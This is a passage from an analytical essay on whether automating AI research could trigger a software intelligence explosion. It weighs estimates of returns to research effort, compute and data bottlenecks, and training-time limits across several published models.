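Yet efficiency partly depends on compute, because finding more efficient methods takes research, and an automated laboratory does its research on chips. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has already made several improvements to its own running costs autonomously. More compute would allow a wider search for such improvements, but it would not determine how many are left or how hard they are to find, so two laboratories with identical chips could still progress at different speeds. Favaro and Clark's claim is more convincing if it is narrowed to say that compute is the main thing a fully automated laboratory would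 still have to obtain from outside.

Training a new model also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days. Suppose that each generation takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If a tenfold increase in research effort made research ten times faster, the research would take nine days, but a generation would still take 3.3 months, so the cycle would be only 1.8 times as fast. Each new model might still be a bigger improvement than the last. A laboratory could also use extra chips to shorten the training run, or keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention post-training as a possible workaround, but they have no direct evidence of how much training delays would matter.

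Compute can replace some kinds of data, just as it can replace labour. *AI 2027* forecasts that the leading company will use 20% of its compute to generate data. More chips would help less in biology, where some of the data has to come from living cells or patients. A laboratory with plenty of compute could therefore improve its models quickly at AI research but much more slowly at biology.

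## Could progress keep accelerating on a fixed stock of compute?

A fully automated laboratory that could not buy more chips could still do more research by improving its software, which would let it run more AI researchers on the same hardware. Progress would accelerate only if this AI workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

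### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the level of software, meaning the amount of useful work that AI systems get out of each unit of compute. Economists commonly assume that a technology like this improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

where *R* is research effort. (The formula leaves out a constant that only sets the units.) The exponent λ (lambda) describes stepping-on-toes. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If it is 0.6, twice the effort makes them only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes fishing-out. If β were zero, a constant research effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1 instead, the same effort adds a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

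After full automation, research effort is proportional to the level of software times the stock of compute, *C*. Replacing *R* with A × C and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β) × C^λ

If *C* stays fixed, this growth rate rises as software improves only when λ is larger than β. The ratio r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Every doubling of software also doubles the effort of an automated laboratory, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress slows unless compute grows.

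Small differences in *r* have large effects. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so the tenth takes about two months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would finish in about four and a half years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% more time than the last, and the tenth takes more than two years.

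Progress could still be fast after the acceleration fades, because in practice compute will keep growing. When *r* is below 1, the growth rate of software eventually settles at *r*/(1−*r*) times the growth rate of compute, which is four times at *r* = 0.8. If compute doubled every year, software would then double four times a year, a 16-fold annual improvement, although it could take a few years to reach that pace. At *r* = 0.5, software would double only once a year. Progress at *r* = 0.8 would be much faster than today's, but it would stop speeding up and would depend on a continuing supply of new chips.

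The model assumes that better software multiplies all of the research effort, which favors faster progress. The earlier formula for an automated laboratory gave experiments half the weight. If better software made the AI researchers more productive but didn't reduce the compute each experiment needs, doubling *A* would raise effort by only a factor of √2, and *r* would be half as large.

### What the history of AI says about r

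Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. If the number of researchers in a field doubled every year while algorithmic efficiency doubled 1.4 times a year, *r* was about 1.4. This works only if both grew fairly steadily, and the estimate depends on what counts as research effort.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted the people who had published papers in each area of AI. Their central estimate of *r* is 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that such a count can miss researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. That would distort *r* if the number of those researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted.

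In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also began with computer vision, where an Epoch AI analysis implied an *r* of about 1.4. They then adjusted it to fit an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. They doubled it to 2.8 because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model, which they judged more useful than extra copies of the old one. They raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because the laboratory's compute for experiments would not grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy gains that each larger generation of hardware had opened up. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the good ideas that people and AI systems would use up before full automation, leaving 1.2. Several of these adjustments are as large as the disagreement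 they are meant to settle, and Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
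| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models, the most relevant case, lies entirely above it. However, the language model estimate covers a period when compute grew very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have been possible only because of larger training runs.

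This error could be large. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older models with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly at large scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 is a gain of only 9% a year. If fixed hardware allowed only gains of that kind, *r* would be about 0.1, given how fast laboratories have been hiring.

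Other omissions could make the true *r* higher. Most estimates cover only pretraining, although much recent progress has come from post-training and from giving models better tools. Chan and colleagues add that one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. If so, more capable AI would enlarge the workforce by more than the formula assumes. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would now be the best way to improve them.

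### How fast and how far

Taken at face value, the historical estimates imply that progress would keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.4. With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

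The calculation assumes that *r* stays at its historical level and that nothing else slows research down. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, but λ has a large effect on how quickly, and the value used here is unusual. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of stepping-on-toes. If λ were 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use for stepping-on-toes, and *r* stayed the same, progress would take about three years, instead of 17 months, to reach ten times its starting pace.

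Davidson and Houlden simulated a fuller version of the process, starting when a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour immediately grows 900-fold, while compute for experiments stays fixed. They assume that software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, based on several rough methods, including a survey of five AI researchers. After that jump, *r* determines whether the pace rises or falls. They let *r* decline steadily to zero as software approaches a limit, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten away.

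They ran the simulation many times with different values and measured how much progress fitted into a short period.

| Progress, at the pace of recent years | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of recent progress roughly separate GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, or that version from OpenAI's o3, and correspond to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to growth in hardware, so a laboratory with fixed hardware would need six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

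The initial jump explains nearly all of the one-year results. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed at that speed, the laboratory would achieve six years of software progress in a year. About 60% of the simulations start with a jump of more than six. Ten years of overall progress would require a jump of 20, and about 17% start above that. These shares are almost the same as the 57% and 18% in the table. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. An automated laboratory could therefore compress several years of progress into one even if *r* were somewhat below 1. A high *r* would matter more in the years that followed.

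The size of the jump therefore matters as much as *r* and is just as uncertain. AI systems that automate only part of research will already have made some of the easier improvements, so the jump at full automation may be smaller. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the speedup builds up over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, at 59%, and the chance of fitting in ten years rose to 32%, partly because this version starts further from the limits of software and assumes a higher *r*. The results hardly changed in another version, in which each acceleration also required shorter training runs. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting its specific numbers.

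### Is the present loop strong enough?

All of this concerns a laboratory that has already automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop, which still includes people, could sustain itself. In their model, it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

The return to research comes first. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1. The next is the gain in capability from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 15 points that come with each tenfold increase in effective compute are equivalent to 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. The last number, *x*, is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point. It is the hardest to measure, so they solve for the value it would need:

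1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.15

The loop would sustain itself if a model that scored one point higher made research 15% more productive. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

The actual figure has probably been lower than 15% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

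Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also needs compute as well as labour, so the gain for research as a whole is smaller than the gain for engineers. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest point may have added considerably more than the first. They conclude that the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be strengthening.

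Their model also allows a rough check of the fully automated case. Older estimates they cite imply that one extra point has about the same effect as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If research depended on AI labour alone, that would be enough to reach the threshold. If experiments supplied half of the research effort, the gain would be only 7.5–15%, which reaches the threshold only at the top of the range. The check leaves out improvements that let AI researchers run on less compute, so the real loop could be stronger.

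The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew on the same model but was more sceptical, concluding that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that returns diminish at every stage. Real research is harder than benchmarks, so impressive test results yield much smaller gains in practice. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far, but still predicts extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

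Cunningham and colleagues' own numbers suggest a smaller gap, since 15% is only about 1.7 times 9%. But the gap depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers. If productivity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2 over the same 16 points, as technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop would need to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. A gap like Naam's is therefore plausible for the loop as it was in 2026, if one distrusts the engineers' fourfold estimate.

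Naam's other points are less decisive. Steady progress has required exponentially growing resources, but *r* already reflects this. Even at *r* = 1.9, a laboratory would have to keep increasing its research effort to maintain a steady pace. With full automation, though, better software supplies some or all of the increase.

The absence of visible acceleration is also weak evidence against a self-amplifying loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a loop can become self-amplifying well before the rate of progress visibly changes, because the effect is small at first. Heavy spending on chips and staff can also produce fast progress without such a loop. To tell whether a loop is self-amplifying, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement contributes to the next.

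The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, called its argument cogent in a preface but said it necessarily rests on many assumptions. Smith was agnostic about an explosion and doubted that it mattered much in practice whether one happened, because AI would become strongly superhuman either way. Chan and colleagues, who were not replying to Naam, agree that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold. Unlike Naam, they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

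### Capability and efficiency have to improve together

Representing the level of software as a single number requires an awkward, unstated assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

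Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would limit the overall speedup. With 10% of the work left to people, Amdahl's law would cap it at ten times. Tadepalli gets a higher cap, about 370 times, by assuming that abundant AI work on some tasks can partly compensate for scarce human work on others. If only capability improved, AI could take on more tasks, but the laboratory would have to spread the same number of AI researchers across all of them while ideas kept getting harder to find.

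Each condition has its own version of *r*, which must be greater than 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and gets a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of those rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so efficiency only just meets the condition.

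Measuring capability is more difficult, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. An earlier study attributed 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would stop in this scenario. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. The resulting return is 3.45, which means that each time cumulative research effort doubles, the ceiling set by human work rises about 11-fold, although it would only need to double.

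These central values satisfy both conditions, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7%, neither did.

The 49% depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose, and different but equally reasonable ranges would change it, so it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Historical data this noisy could not support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore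 help most to settle the question. The four estimates that Tadepalli combined range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

Full recursive self-improvement would make the capability condition irrelevant, because AI would already do every task. The efficiency condition would still have to hold, as it did in 56% of the draws. This is only a rough guide, because people always do some of the work in Tadepalli's model, and full automation would need a different model.

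### What the models leave out

In most of these models, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, without waiting for a new system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations rapidly falls towards zero. This kind of runaway growth is therefore harder to reach than an *r* above 1 would suggest.

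Burtsev measures how much improvement each improvement produces in the next cycle, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. In that model too, the length of a cycle limits how fast gains can compound, no matter how much research the laboratory does in between.

The models also treat software as one thing that improves smoothly, but AI will help with some parts of it much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another 4.5% of the original cost. Some improvements also reach a limit early. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice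 as fast on that chip.

The models do not allow for a change in how AI research works either. Davidson and Houlden assume that past trends continue, so their simulation leaves out the possibility that a superhuman researcher discovers a radically better approach, or that the current approach runs out of improvements. Tadepalli counts superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency on existing tasks. The formula is also untested at these speeds. Chan and colleagues note that economists have mostly checked it against technologies that grew by a few percent a year.

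Studying one laboratory at a time can understate the loop's strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each improvement at either of two competing laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each laboratory's gains would die away if it were alone, but with both, each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much in the next round, so the gains compound. Burtsev shows that an industry can cross the threshold like this even when none of its members does. Published research and shared software would strengthen the effect, and secrecy would weaken it.

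The most serious gap may be experimental compute. Tadepalli leaves it out, while Davidson and Houlden assume that AI labour can partly replace it. But in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a model to data from four leading laboratories and got conflicting answers about whether it can.

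## What could still hold the loop back?

Millions of AI researchers would achieve little if they spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this waiting matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce experimental compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute limits progress however much labour is added.

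### Experimental compute

Let *L* be AI labour and *E* experimental compute. If the two have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, research output is

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

With both inputs at 1, output is also 1. Raising labour to 10 gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. With unlimited labour the first term vanishes, which leaves 1/0.5 = 2. However many AI researchers the laboratory runs, they can at most double its output. Other elasticities give very different results:

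| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The earlier formula for a fully automated laboratory had an elasticity of exactly 1, so it had no ceiling. A laboratory whose research output hit a ceiling at double its old level would keep improving its models, but the improvements would no longer speed up its research. Whitfill and Wu conclude that with an elasticity below 1, a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

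They estimated the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The laboratories bought far more compute per employee, as they should have if compute can easily replace labour, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

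The second version of the model counts experiments instead of calculations, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they cannot easily replace something. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

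An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, that laboratories use 30 times as much research compute per researcher, and that frontier runs use 100 times as much compute. If we count calculations, the price fell tenfold and use per researcher rose 30-fold, which implies an elasticity of log 30/log 10, or about 1.5. If we count frontier-scale experiments, the price rose tenfold and the number per researcher fell by 70%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5.

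Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed. It also fits poorly with the estimated 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that went to experiments in 2024. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. One point in favour of the second estimate is that adding the size of frontier runs to the first changed the result, which should not have happened if the first were correct.

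The most important question is whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. If they do, laboratories bought so much compute because their researchers could not make progress without it, and a laboratory with fixed hardware would soon have more AI researchers than it could use. If they don't, laboratories may have bought compute mainly because it was cheap, and AI researchers could manage with less by thinking harder about each experiment.

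Even if experiments have to grow along with frontier models, AI researchers might learn more from small ones. A laboratory that can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run can do a thousand experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, the effective number of experiments would rise without more chips. Models already choose small experiments well, but there is much less evidence that they can predict full-scale results.

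So far, people have managed to extrapolate from small experiments to larger ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) discusses an argument by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software intelligence explosion simulation, that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments are anywhere near frontier size. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have made them very large a few years ago. Both points are compatible with the evidence, because frontier runs and small experiments have grown together.

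*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2025), gives a more general reason why the elasticity could be high or low. If good ideas are scattered at random, even a brilliant researcher has to test as many ideas as anyone else. If they follow a pattern, a researcher who understands it can skip most of the tests. The elasticity may therefore differ between parts of AI research and could fall as researchers use up the ideas that are easy to predict.

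### Gains that appear only at large scale

A laboratory with fixed hardware would also lose the gains from using good methods in ever larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They trained small language models with individual improvements removed and found that most saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, made small-scale training only 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for other improvements brought the total to about 76 times.

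The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated the trend to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was far below that of the largest runs, and got a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,400-fold. Tadepalli's figure of 9% a year for progress on fixed hardware is based on an earlier version of this study.

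If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from the growing benefit of two old ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with recent models that divide their work among specialised parts. The efficiency of these models appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

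However, the large numbers are extrapolations. The biggest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and a small error in the LSTM's trend would greatly change the 352-fold figure. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. But Josephson's review of published work, which included tests on a model with 165 million parameters, supports the same conclusion. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, compared with 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale.

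Small-scale tests can also miss good ideas. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. An automated laboratory that tested only at small scale might discard its most valuable discoveries.

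In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought considers the possibility that algorithmic progress would run half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve *r*, the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. Even Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.95. Forethought otherwise expects acceleration, but thinks such a slowdown could very plausibly prevent it.

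Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute times algorithm quality, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute of 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

They also offer a counter-argument. Developers expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would pay off in larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that best use a fixed budget, and they could not have tested a method that needed far more compute than anyone had. If hardware stopped growing, people or AI systems would search for different things. The record of past inventions cannot refute this, because it contains only what developers chose to look for.

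There is some evidence that small-scale progress can be fast when people pursue it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. In less than two years, entrants cut the time 32-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.4. The contest produced Muon, a training method that reduced the time by 21% and later spread to models with up to a trillion parameters. But many other entries used techniques developed elsewhere, and some gains came from using the chips better, which has a limit. The contest makes the counter-argument plausible, but it doesn't show that such progress could continue for long.

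### Data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares two open models, Llama 2 and the much later and stronger Qwen3. Their designs are almost identical, but Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificial text covering mathematics, code and the kinds of question used in benchmarks. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers. If progress depends on this human knowledge, an automated laboratory would need it too, and could not produce it from chips alone.

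Millidge relied on experience in the field and offered no detailed measurements, but suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven model designs with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs.

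That result may not carry over to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection helps them more. Many improvements in model design also keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that cannot show up in experiments with small models. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and selecting more carefully from a fixed collection eventually stops helping. Further gains would then have to come from artificial data, which Patel and Han did not test.

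Forethought argues that the loop doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data, because better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem, because AI systems that have overtaken human experts can no longer improve by copying them.

AI systems could still improve by practising on tasks with automatic checks, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A system could also think for a long time to find a better solution than it usually would, then train its successor to reach that solution quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, says automated researchers could reproduce much of the past progress in data selection themselves by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

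Forethought expects a further difficulty when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written so much about it. A new design would have no textbooks, discussions or examples, so an AI system might be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours. It would have to write the missing material itself or learn from fewer examples.

Forethought thinks these problems would slow progress, probably by less than half, but would not prevent it from accelerating. Suppose that successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the last. This pattern holds only if the proportional delay stays about the same. If poor data caused growing delays, so that the steps took 1.5, 2 and then about 2.67 times as long, each would last 18 months and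 progress would not accelerate.

Whether good data runs short probably depends on how much of research can be checked automatically. Code is easy to check, but the choice of a research direction is not. Data may therefore run short first for learning to choose directions, which is the skill models most need to acquire.

### Training time

Final training runs can last three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. A laboratory could shorten a run by giving it more chips. If a three-month run used a tenth of the laboratory's chips, using all of them could in principle finish it in about nine days. Experiments would stop during that time, but afterwards they could also use the tenth that the run would have occupied. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the chips have to exchange results and each update to the model can't begin until the previous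 one is finished.

A laboratory could also use better algorithms to shorten training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research makes training four times as efficient in each generation. The laboratory could keep every run at three months and quadruple the effective compute behind each new model. Or it could make each run half as long as the last and still double the effective compute. The runs would then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and even an endless series would take only six months in total. But each generation would improve less than it would with three-month runs, and research would have to deliver its fourfold gain in less and less time.

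Many improvements don't need another major training run. Developers can train an existing model further, give it better tools or change how it plans its work. Cunningham and Shetty expect AI agents to do well at this kind of improvement because they can try ideas with few resources, and less well at pretraining, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at full size. Progress might therefore be quick after a major training run and then pause until the next one finishes. This would make the loop slower and less even, but training time seems a weaker obstacle than experimental compute because a laboratory has several ways to shorten training.

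### Friction and low-hanging fruit

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects many smaller losses to add up and slow the loop. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he predicted that AI would become central to AI development, but that progress would be closer to linear than exponential. He argued that as a laboratory uses more agents and compute, it loses more of their work to repetition and complexity.

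Lambert's first reason is that research agents do best when they have a single score to improve, whereas the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when developers have to avoid damaging other skills. The TasteVal results weakly support this reason, because models did worse when they could not see how their work would be scored.

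The second reason is that agents running in parallel interfere with one another. One person may be able to direct three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Full recursive self-improvement would remove this limit on human direction, because AI systems would direct the agents. Lambert makes the related point that copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and this would still apply. The third reason, competition over money and chips, might also still apply for as long as people decide who gets them.

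Cunningham and Shetty turn a similar intuition into a model. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. If *m* is the share of apples within the agent's reach and *x* is the amount spent, the shares left on the tree are

Agent alone: m × e^(−ax) + (1 − m)

Person alone: e^(−hx)

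where *a* and *h* are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose that the agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them five times as fast as a person, with *a* = 5 and *h* = 1. After spending of 0.5, the agent has left 45% of the apples and the person 61%. At about 0.9 they are level. At 2, the agent is stuck with 40% left, and the person is down to 14%. A second agent of the same kind would be of little use, because it could reach only the branches that the first had already cleared.

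In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, and then progress returns to the human pace. Evidence from early 2026 fits this fairly well. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code for training a small model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, cutting the training time by around 11%, mostly through small adjustments. In the GPT-2 contest, two improvements by AI systems saved about 1% each. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study of the same contest in which agents found cheap improvements at first, but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup.

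Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents at the time could reach work that would take a professional between a week and a month. AI models have since surpassed the best human experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, so they can presumably reach higher branches now. Cunningham and Shetty's model allows for this, and self-improvement could still sustain itself if each generation reached enough new apples to build a successor that reached even more. That would require each doubling of METR's time horizon to help produce more than one further doubling in the next generation.

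Full automation would remove the main limit in the model, because agents that could do all the work of human researchers could find every improvement that people can. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why progress might stall before that point. It also treats the set of possible improvements as fixed, although a major invention such as the Transformer makes many new small improvements possible. Agents that cannot make such inventions would depend on people to make them.

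### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct way to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute would be to give research teams random amounts of each and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AIs in place of human researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

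We would learn little about the limits of automation from the survey, because the possible answers are too close together. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference no manager could reliably detect. A hundredfold increase in labour would about double output in the first case and multiply it by 30 in the second. A laboratory can't hire that many more people for an experiment, but it can run that many more agents, so the version with AI researchers could be more informative as well as cheaper.

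Such a trial would also have to check whether advances made on small models hold up at full size. A laboratory could give each team a different limit on the size of its experiments, then test each team's best ideas in one much larger run. If the teams restricted to small experiments did almost as well as the others, experiments would not need to grow with frontier models, and Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate would be much less convincing.

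Other tests could address the remaining disputes. Patel and Han suggest repeating their comparison of data and model designs with larger training runs, and checking whether training on artificial data made from a small, excellent collection works better than training on the original several times. To test whether progress has depended on scale only because of what developers were looking for, a laboratory could have several generations of agents try to get as much capability as possible from the same training budget. If the gains continued, the historical record would be a poor guide to what a laboratory with fixed hardware could achieve.

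## How fast could the supply of compute grow?

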